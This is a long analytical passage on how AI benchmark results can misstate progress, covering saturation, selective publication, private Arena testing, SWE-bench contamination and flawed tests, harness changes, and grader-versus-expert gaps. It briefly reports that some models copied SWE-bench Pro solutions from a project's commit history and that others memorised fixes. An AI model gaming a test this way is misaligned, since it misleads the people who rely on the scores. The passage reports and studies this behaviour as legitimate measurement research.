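A benchmark also stays in use only if other researchers report scores on it. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how, before the current generation of models, researchers could in principle test a method on any data set, but reviewers criticised unusual choices, so researchers tended to choose safe ones. An excellent lease-review benchmark could therefore fall out of use.

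Studies of benchmarks tend to inherit this filter. For their saturation study, Akhtar and colleagues read 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025, which mentioned 190 benchmarks. To enter the study from this source, a benchmark had to appear in at least five reports and have a reasonably current leaderboard. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) applied a similar rule, keeping benchmarks that at least two of five recent release reports cited. Both rules make sense for studying influential benchmarks, but they remove the ones that are reported less often, which are needed to find out what happens to such benchmarks.

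Developers also stop reporting scores on tests that models have largely solved. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without reported scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, or MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Several models had already passed 90% on MMLU, so buyers would have learned very little from another high score. The same paper warns that developers may also leave out a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons, and readers can't tell which reason applies from an empty cell in a table.

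Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those over five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. The number of benchmarks counted as saturated also depends on how saturation is measured. When they compared the top three models instead of the top five, only 48% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five bands, although their ranking by saturation barely changed. It is therefore plausible that older benchmarks are saturated more often, but the exact proportions are uncertain.

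### Why difficulty affects the measured rate

The timing of a benchmark's life affects how fast progress looks, because scores don't rise evenly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models the score of a system with ability $C$ on a benchmark of difficulty $D$ as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how sharply scores respond to ability. The curve is shaped like a stretched S. It is almost flat while the test is far too hard, steep when the score is near 50%, and flat again near 100%. Underneath, the log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal $\alpha(C-D)$, so they rise in a straight line as ability grows.

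Suppose the log-odds rise by 1.5 a year on four tests that differ only in difficulty:

| Score at the start | After one year | After two years | Two-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 17% | 16 points |
| 10% | 33% | 69% | 59 points |
| 50% | 82% | 95% | 45 points |
| 90% | 98% | 99% | 9 points |

Progress is identical in all four rows, but the score on the second test rises by more than six times as many points as the score on the fourth. Someone designing a new benchmark will aim for something like the second row, because a test that every model fails or every model passes is no use for comparing them. That makes it attractive to start with a test just beyond what current models can do, where scores are about to enter the steep part of the curve.

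Retiring tests makes the effect larger even if the systems don't change. The average gain over the four tests is 32 points. If researchers drop the test that began at 90% because it is solved, the average rises to 40. If they also lose interest in the one that began at 1%, perhaps because its score hardly moved in the first year, the average rises to 52.

Working in log-odds fixes the part of this that comes from the curve, since every row then gains 3. It doesn't help if the dropped tests cover work on which ability is growing more slowly. Difficulty is also hard to estimate from scores at the bottom of the curve. *Rosetta Stone* says it probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the available scores come from models that did badly on them.

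Replacing a test can also change the measured rate of improvement. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems' results on two versions of the time horizon measurement from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate. When the horizon doubled on the old version, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so switching versions would show faster growth for the same systems. The estimate is rough because it uses only seven systems. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39, where 1 would mean that growth was the same on both versions.

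All this inflates the gap between checkable and hard-to-check tasks only if it happens more on one side, which it might. When a maths test becomes too easy, someone can write harder problems with a new answer key, so there is nearly always a maths test on which scores are rising quickly. Replacing a test that lawyers grade means hiring lawyers again. If people replace such tests less often, the hard-to-check record will contain more old tests with scores stuck near the top and more overly difficult ones with scores stuck near the bottom. Progress will then look slower even if ability is growing just as fast. Akhtar and colleagues can't settle this, because they excluded benchmarks with ambiguous scoring and took one snapshot of the leaderboards instead of following them over time.

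### Publishing the scores

Most scores for the leading models come from the companies that made them. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), which assembled results for 34 models, found that independent checks arrive weeks or months after a release. *GardenBench* (2026) points out that a developer can run many tests and publish the flattering ones. Outsiders have no list of the tests the developer left out.

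Even published scores can be inflated. Google's paper on its Gemini models reported 71.8% on MMLU, but *GardenBench* cites an outside team that measured 65.22% with the same number of worked examples in the prompt. Reiter (2025) reports that the researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and got a much lower score than OpenAI had. Reiter thinks OpenAI had adjusted the set-up in a way that was perhaps defensible but made comparison with other systems meaningless. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who told an interviewer that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

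These cases show that scores can be too high, but not that gains are too high, because the difference between two scores doesn't change if both are off by the same amount. They are also individual incidents, and two of the three models involved, Gemini and o1, date from 2023 and 2024.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests more systematically whether models look more capable on the benchmarks developers report. This would happen if developers train towards the benchmarks they report, or report only those on which their models do well. The team went through the publications of eight large developers and sorted benchmarks by whether any of them had ever reported a score on them. Using 19 benchmarks from 2024 or later, the team then estimated each model's ability separately from the two sets. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the reported set, about a fifth of a year's progress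 at the rate the paper estimates. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large (p-values from 0.10 to 0.37), so this could easily be chance.

The result is reassuring, but nineteen benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The test would also miss a company that publishes its good results on a popular benchmark and withholds its bad ones, because a benchmark counted as reported if one developer had mentioned it once. The sorted list has 26 reported benchmarks and 15 unreported ones, and the only benchmark with "writing" in its name is unreported. This is what one would expect if developers preferred to publish scores on checkable tasks, but a single case doesn't prove that they do.

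### One source for most of the evidence

Independent sources avoid these temptations, but there may be few of them. Costa's record of 62 AI systems up to August 2026 includes 71 events with a substantive number, such as a benchmark result or the outcome of a field experiment. METR supplied 52 of the 71, or 73.2%. Costa's sum of the squared source shares is 0.542. Its reciprocal is 1.85, so the record is about as concentrated as one with slightly fewer than two equally large sources.

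The 52 results are less varied than they sound, because they all come from METR's tests of 26 of the systems. Costa recorded two time horizons for each system, one at a 50% success rate and one at 80%, and the two share most of their errors because they come from the same runs. If METR's tasks happen to suit AI systems unusually well, all 52 results are too high, and adding more results from those tasks wouldn't correct the bias.

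Costa's percentages describe the audit's sample, not the whole field. The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose the systems by hand to try to relate computing power to ability. METR's time horizons were one of the two quantities needed, so a large share for METR was more or less guaranteed. *Rosetta Stone*, which aimed to include as many scores as possible, collected 1,324 across 38 benchmarks. It is fair to conclude that forecasts based on time horizons depend heavily on one organisation's choice of tasks, though Costa is careful not to present this as a criticism of METR.

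Of the 27 closed systems in the sample, 19 had no public estimate of the computing power used to train them, and none of the 35 systems with openly available weights had a METR time horizon. Only seven systems had both figures. Developers decide what to disclose and evaluators decide what to test, so the figures aren't missing at random, and a statistical method that assumes they are will give wrong results.

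### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed evidence of selective publication comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that has no automatic grader. Anyone can type in a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. From January to March 2025 they also sampled contests on the live site, where they could spot models that companies were testing under false names. Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. A company could look at the private ratings, release the variant it liked and leave the other ratings unpublished.

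Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If $N$ ratings scatter around the true value in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest will on average exceed the truth by

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] - \mu = c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N$ is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. Singh and colleagues simulated this and reported a gain of roughly 100 points from ten variants in one passage, and roughly 50 points from 20 variants in another. The figures are compatible only if the spread differs, at about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second.

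In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected mainly that the variance had been chosen arbitrarily, so the 100 points had nothing to do with the real Arena. It put the true boost at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the boost shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the released model. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of the time.

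Singh and colleagues also tested this with real submissions. They submitted the same model twice under different names and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the identical pair's error margins overlap and that the difference is ordinary noise. A company exploits this noise when it picks the best of many results. The margins of about 21 points imply a standard deviation of about 11, so the best of 27 identical models would be rated about 22 points too high until new votes came in.

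LMArena's argument is stronger for variants that really differ. If voters prefer one version and the company releases it, users get a better-liked model and the higher rating is deserved. Fresh votes won't remove that advantage, and they shouldn't if the goal is to measure progress. It is still unclear whether voters' preferences reflect quality. Raji and colleagues, among others, warned in 2021 that developers who care too much about one leaderboard may tailor their models to it without advancing the technology, and Singh and colleagues repeat that warning.

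The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues say that an unstated policy favoured a few large companies, and they found no academic group testing privately. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer can submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere or its research arm, which has its own models on the leaderboard (they disclose this), and LMArena was defending its product. The later NeurIPS conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the central claims about private testing and biased scores but replaces Meta's name with "one provider". LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

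Chatbot Arena covers a mixture of requests, but its grading relies on human opinion, so it belongs with the evidence on hard-to-check work. If private testing grew more common over the years, it made progress on the leaderboard look faster than it was. That would narrow the measured gap between checkable and hard-to-check tasks rather than create the gap that the verifiability thesis describes.

Small tests have the same weakness. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) discusses how scientific studies that use machine learning report higher accuracy when they have fewer data points. More data shouldn't make a properly trained model worse, so the likely causes are overfitting and the tendency to publish good results. Expert-graded tests stay small because expert grading is expensive. If a model's true score is 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points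 on 200 tasks and 1.1 points on 2,000. A developer who published the best of ten equally good attempts would gain over 5 points on the small test and under 2 on the large one. Readers would seldom notice, since only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, according to *EvalSafetyGap*.

### Which way the filters push

The skew towards programming is well established, at least for tests of extended work. If progress in programming is unusually fast, the skew is enough to make benchmark averages a poor guide to progress across the economy. These studies don't show whether it also creates a false gap between checkable and hard-to-check tasks, because none of them measured how fast AI was improving at tasks without benchmarks. Wang and colleagues identified which job families have few tests, but those few tests could still be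 typical of the family's tasks.

The indirect evidence is mixed on the direction of the bias. Frequently replacing worn-out maths and coding tests would exaggerate progress on checkable tasks. Private testing on a human-judged leaderboard and lucky results on small expert-graded tests would exaggerate progress on hard-to-check tasks. Nobody has measured these effects on a common scale, so it is unclear which is larger.

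The uncertainty is greater when few tasks have benchmarks. If only one task in a hundred has one, a correlation of 0.06 between improving quickly and having a benchmark is enough to produce the six-point error in the 1,000-task example. Reliably detecting a correlation that small would take a random sample of about 2,200 tasks, with progress on each measured without a benchmark.

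## Training effort that follows a benchmark

Once a benchmark is popular, developers train for it, and some of that work raises the score without making the systems better at the tasks it is meant to represent. SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks, is a well-documented case.

### From a target to a training set

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of problems that people had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests grade the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass on the new code, while the rest check that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

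A published benchmark doesn't improve any model by itself, but it gives developers a shared target because they know others will compare their scores. Developers routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores in model announcements, and OpenAI also used the benchmark to track progress under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. As top scores approached the limit, developers began moving to a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the center's public dashboard would also switch.

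People then copy the benchmark's format into training, since any repaired bug that comes with tests can become a practice task. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) lists models called SWE-Gym-32B, SWE-smith-32B and SWE-Lego-32B, whose names indicate they were built for this kind of task. Training on the paper's own practice tasks raised a fairly small open model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%.

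Developers can also use the benchmark score to choose between versions of a model. As with private testing on Chatbot Arena, this favours versions that scored well by chance as well as those that are better.

A benchmark's problems can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. SWE-bench's problems come from public projects, so a model may have been trained on both the bug report and the human fix before it is tested.

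Remembering an answer raises only the score on that one problem. Practice on similar problems raises ability, because it should also help with new bugs of the same kind. How much it helps with other work is less clear, because a programmer in an ordinary job can't assume that a bug report describes the problem fully or that someone has already written tests for the right fix.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

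In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

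In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail of the solution that was missing from the description. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were hardest for models. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, still well above the earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% was already close to the limit.

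Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models as judges to look for overly strict tests in all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. On problems that earlier evidence had sorted into good and bad, the judges flagged 89% of the bad ones and 4% of the good ones. They flagged 23% of the full benchmark. The 30 best leaderboard submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged problems, compared with 88% of the rest.

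Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests, and 61% of 2,186 previously rejected fixes passed. Some of those fixes are probably wrong, because 29% of failed fixes also passed when they made the model loosen the tests for problems that neither judge had flagged. Other tests are too weak. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted.

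OpenAI also checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the human fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including the line numbers. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check with human experts asking the questions. For every model tested, the experts found clear signs of memorization on more than 65% of the problems, and recall of the actual fix or tests on more than 18%.

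OpenAI concluded from this that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training. The evidence of exposure is strong, but the claim about gains needs more evidence. If memory raised every model's score by the same amount, it wouldn't contribute to the gains, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of older and newer models' exposure. It did report that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the entire latest rise, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory could therefore explain that rise, though nobody has shown that it does.

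### What 80% on SWE-bench Pro means

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark as well and withdrew the recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious. In one, AI agents investigated the tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the share of broken tasks as about 30%.

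It would be easy to conclude that 70% is the highest honest score, but the faults don't all lower scores. OpenAI sorts them into four categories. Overly strict tests, underspecified prompts and misleading prompts can all make a correct fix fail. Low-coverage tests do the opposite and let incomplete fixes pass. The benchmark then divides like this:

| Share of all tasks | Agents' count | Engineers' count |
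|---|---|---|
| No fault found | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Low-coverage tests: an incomplete fix can pass | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Other faults: a correct fix can fail | 23.3% | 24.7% |

The engineers' split is approximate because they could give a task several labels. A model that passed everything in the first two rows and nothing in the third would score about 75% to 77%. A score just above 70% could come from nearly perfect work on the sound tasks, or from weaker work plus some incomplete fixes that passed.

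At 80.3%, a model has passed 587 tasks. Even if it passed everything in the first two rows, at least 26 of the 587 must come from the third row, or 36 by the engineers' count. On those tasks it satisfied a test that could reject a correct fix. This can happen innocently, since a model may choose the same function name as the original programmer because it's the obvious name. It may also remember the fix or copy it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June, after finding that some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history, its record of past changes. (OpenAI's own coding agent had done badly on the benchmark, with 31 points in that firm's index against 64 to 84 on other tests, so the company had something to gain from its retirement.)

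At the other extreme, a model that scored 80.3% might have passed every broken task. It would then have solved only 73% of the sound tasks, or 70% by the engineers' count. The same score could therefore reflect a success rate anywhere from 70% to 100% on the sound tasks, so we can learn very little from a lead of a few points at this level.

The faults can't explain the whole rise, though. If models had failed every broken task at the start and passed every one at the end, those tasks would account for 34.1 of the 57 points on the engineers' count, and the score on sound tasks would still have doubled from 35% to 70%. Some of that gain could come from copying, which can raise scores on sound tasks too. The test may also have been run differently over time. Scale AI, which released the benchmark, got the early scores with one standard harness, the program that connects a model to a test and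 controls what the model can see and do. According to Morph, a software vendor that tracks the leaderboard, many of the newest models have no standardised score on the public tasks, only figures from their developers or none at all.

### One model, two scores

Changing the harness can raise a benchmark score more than moving to a new generation of models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives two top scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

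With the foundation's Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. Astra's scores also depended on how much reasoning it did before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
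|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did better with no reasoning than it did with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. (It also did worse with a little reasoning than with none on the Standard harness, which is odd.)

OpenAI had found the same weakness in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after investigating an official score of 7.8% that seemed too low to be right. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In this case, the benchmark attracted effort that raised the score without changing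 the model.

Both of Astra's scores are real. Customers who use OpenAI's products get the memory features, so 99.9% may be the better guide to what they can do with the model, while 62.7% is the fairer comparison with other companies' models. Mixing them exaggerates progress. OpenAI announced Astra with the 99.9% figure, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared that with Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92.1 points. On the Standard harness the gain is 54.9 points, so about 40% of the apparent progress came from switching harness.

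Costa puts the general point in an equation, which in simplified form is

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta;\, p,\, r,\, j) + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the score, $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ and $v$ are the benchmark and its version, $p$ is the procedure (including the harness), $r$ is the computing budget, $j$ is the judge and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A rise in $Y$ is good evidence of a rise in $\theta$ only if the other terms stay the same.

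### Public tasks against fresh ones

Running the same old and new models on fresh or private tasks of the same kind is a direct way to measure how much of a gain is specific to the public test. If the public score rises by 30 points and the fresh score by 10, the other 20 points come from something specific to the public tasks. The comparison needs models from two dates, since models from a single date may score lower on fresh tasks simply because those tasks are harder.

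SWE-bench Pro makes this possible because Scale AI also keeps a private set, which has 276 tasks from the code of 18 start-ups. In September 2025 Scale AI published scores on both sets. Wombatech, a site that reproduces a copy of the leaderboard from June 2026, and Morph, with one from September, supply the later scores:

| Models compared | Public tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.7% to 51.9% (+29.2) | 17.8% to 47.1% (+29.3) |
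| Muse Spark to Muse Spark 1.1 | 55.0% to 61.5% (+6.5) | 44.7% to 51.5% (+6.8) |

Scores are lower on the private tasks every time, but the gains are nearly the same. In log-odds, the Claude models gained 1.30 on the public tasks and 1.41 on the private ones. If the progress came from memorizing the public tasks, the private gains should have been smaller.

I wouldn't rely on this too heavily. The later figures are second-hand, some entries used different harnesses, and the private scores have margins of error of about six points either way, so the small Muse Spark gain could be chance. Morph's list also has no private score above 51.5%, so the last part of the public rise, from about 60% to 80.3%, can't be checked against private scores. Still, the Claude result is what we would expect if practice had mostly taught the models to fix bugs.

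Chen and colleagues disguised the projects behind the SWE-bench Verified problems without changing what the code did. They renamed files and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered and rewrote some of the code, and paraphrased the bug reports. Scores fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for the three models that attempted all 500 problems, and by 14.4 points for a fourth that attempted only the 300 problems with the strongest signs of memorisation. Renaming caused most of the drop, while paraphrasing the bug reports made almost no difference.

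To check that the disguise hadn't just made the work harder, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The tasks came from *SWE-rebench* (2025), a project that continually collects new ones. GPT-5.4-mini, which had lost 11.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, solved 19 of the 110 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the disguise doesn't add difficulty. A drop of the same proportion as before would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could easily hide a drop that small.

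Memorised answers don't account for all of the loss of 6 to 14 points. Anyone who works on Django, a popular web framework that supplies many of the problems, benefits from knowing its names. That knowledge is real but doesn't transfer to a company's private code. The models also kept most of their ability. The best of the four, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, still solved 66.8% of the disguised problems, down from 72.8%, although it needed about twice as many steps.

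In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private benchmark than on a public one. DeepSeek V4 scored 74% against GPT-5.5's 81% on the public SWE-bench Verified, but 44% against 78% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs into other programming languages. It looked about two months behind the leading American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own evaluations.

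Contamination or narrow training would produce this pattern, but so could the flawed tasks. If 83.6% is the practical maximum on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 solved 97% of the solvable tasks and DeepSeek V4 solved 89%. The difference in log-odds is 1.4, close to the 1.5 on PortBench. This calculation is rough, because models pass some flawed tasks and PortBench gives partial credit. Still, the gap on the public test may be small mostly because both models were near the maximum score. The evaluation also compares two models at one date, so it doesn't measure how much of either developer's progress carried over from one benchmark to the other.

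The same test is possible in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns 300 of the benchmark's questions and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50. Comparing how much OpenAI's models improved on the 50 hidden questions and on the rest would show whether access helped, but 50 questions are only enough to detect a large effect.

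### Would the effort have come anyway?

A defender of the verifiability thesis can accept all this and still argue that developers train on repaired bugs because test suites provide a good training signal, and that they would have done so without a leaderboard. This argument is also consistent with the private scores, since training that really works should help on new code.

The way coding models are trained gives some support to the claim that AI improves fastest on checkable tasks. SWE-RL, an earlier system, rewarded fixes that resembled the human-written one. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) ran the tests and rewarded fixes that passed, partly to reduce shortcuts, and reached 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 41.0% for SWE-RL. The two systems started from different models, so the better reward can't explain the whole gap.

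High spending on code is compatible with either explanation, so the total wouldn't show which is right. Researchers would need a dated list of the training environments that a developer built or bought, with each one's task type, grader, cost and any public benchmark it imitates. Cost matters because the number of tasks is a poor measure of useful effort. SWE-smith has far more tasks than SWE-Gym, but *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* reports slightly worse results with SWE-smith.

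The dates on such a list could show whether a benchmark drew training effort. SWE-bench Verified uses only Python, and SWE-bench Pro added Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Pro's release did not make TypeScript fixes any easier to check, so if developers started buying TypeScript environments only after it came out, the benchmark probably prompted the purchases. If they had already been buying them for a year, something else did.

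Researchers could also compare how much the same training spending improves performance on different tasks. If a million dollars adds ten points on fresh coding tasks and two on fresh legal work, as graded by lawyers, developers have a good reason to prefer code, as the defender says, though the difference could come from plentiful data as well as easy checking. If the gains are similar, the lack of spending on legal work needs another explanation, such as benchmarks or customer demand. Past spending can't settle the question because developers choose projects they expect to work, so randomised training comparisons would be better evidence.

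In February 2026, OpenAI told everyone to stop relying on SWE-bench Verified, and in July it said the same about SWE-bench Pro. Bug fixes were no harder to check after these announcements. If orders for training tasks in the benchmarks' format fell soon afterwards while demand for coding tools kept growing, the benchmarks had been attracting some of the training effort.

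## Automatic graders and expert reviewers on the same work

Comparing public tasks with fresh ones can expose memorised answers, but not a fault that both sets of tests share. To find such a fault, researchers can have the same work graded twice, once by the benchmark's program and once by a person who does that kind of work. The task, model, attempt and harness are identical, so any difference between the two scores comes from the graders.

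The graders can disagree even about code that does exactly what it should. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a task in which a model must write one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 sends the first line of a long warning through the new function and prints the other lines directly. The user sees the right text. But if someone later changes the function so that warnings go to a log file, only the first line will end up there. A test that looks at the output can't object to this, while the rules for the task make it a reason to reject the code. (Lu and colleagues work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent.)

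Disagreement of this kind can distort a benchmark's level, its rate of improvement, or both. As in the earlier example of unit tests, an error of the same size at both dates cancels out of the measured gain. With $A$ for the automatic score, $X$ for the expert score, and 1 and 2 for the two dates,

$$\underbrace{(A_2-A_1)-(X_2-X_1)}_{\text{rate gap}} = \underbrace{(A_2-X_2)}_{\text{level gap, later}}-\underbrace{(A_1-X_1)}_{\text{level gap, earlier}}$$

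The verifiability thesis is about speed, so only the rate gap bears on it.

### METR's comparison of tests and maintainers

METR first compared automatic tests with expert review on a small scale in August 2025. For its *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR staff then read 15 of the patches (proposed code changes). None was ready to use, including the four that had passed. Those four did most of what the task asked for, but they lacked proper tests of their own and often lacked documentation. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four.

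In March 2026 METR published a much larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, or "merges", and these four said whether they would merge each patch. Two were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects are among the 12 in SWE-bench Verified and supply 95 of its 500 issues.

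METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a human or an AI had written each patch. This matters because reviewers seem to hold AI-written code to a higher standard. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of reviewers, 146 respondents were less willing to accept a reorganisation of existing code if an AI had written it, and only 21 were more willing, even though the code had passed its automated checks in both cases. METR's blinding was imperfect, since AI code has recognisable patterns and the maintainers might have remembered some of the human patches.

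For the main analysis, METR used only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted every failed patch as one the maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, METR had the maintainers look at 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid fix for only one issue. The 31 patches weren't a random sample, but METR found that correcting for errors at this rate changed little.

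METR also measured how strict the maintainers were by mixing in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections must be noise or personal taste, because the maintainers judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to mergeable on average. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

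After this adjustment, the automatic grader still scored the models 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers did, with a standard error of 2.7. The gap is nine times its standard error and appears in all three projects, so chance is not a plausible explanation. METR also converted the scores into time horizons. Based on the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, compared with about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts.

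The models may still be able to write mergeable code. METR stresses that each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The reviews also differed from ordinary ones because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

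### Experts as the standard

Calling the 24.2 points "grader error" assumes that the maintainers are right. They are probably closer to the truth than the tests, but they can miss things that a program would catch. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) followed up on 30 merged changes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse.

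Better tests could also close part of the gap without human judgement. *SWE-ABS* (2026), mentioned earlier, used stronger tests on SWE-bench Verified. On 251 of the 500 problems, at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the stronger ones, and scores fell by 14.56 points on average. This drop can't be subtracted from METR's 24.2 because the models and problems differ. But a good part of the code that the original tests accepted was faulty, not just ugly to a maintainer.

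### Whether the gap grew

The evidence on the rate of improvement is much weaker. METR fitted a straight line to each set of scores against the models' release dates. The automatic score rose by 9.6 points a year more than the maintainers' score, with a standard error of 5.5. That gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 20, so the true difference could be zero. The estimate also depends heavily on which models, projects and adjustments go into it:

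| METR's data | Level gap in points (standard error) | Rate gap in points a year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All models, not adjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| State-of-the-art models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

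The third row leaves out only GPT-5, which wasn't the best model available when it came out. METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models, so including it lowers the maintainers' line near the end of the period. Without GPT-5, the rate gap shrinks by more than half and the standard error doubles.

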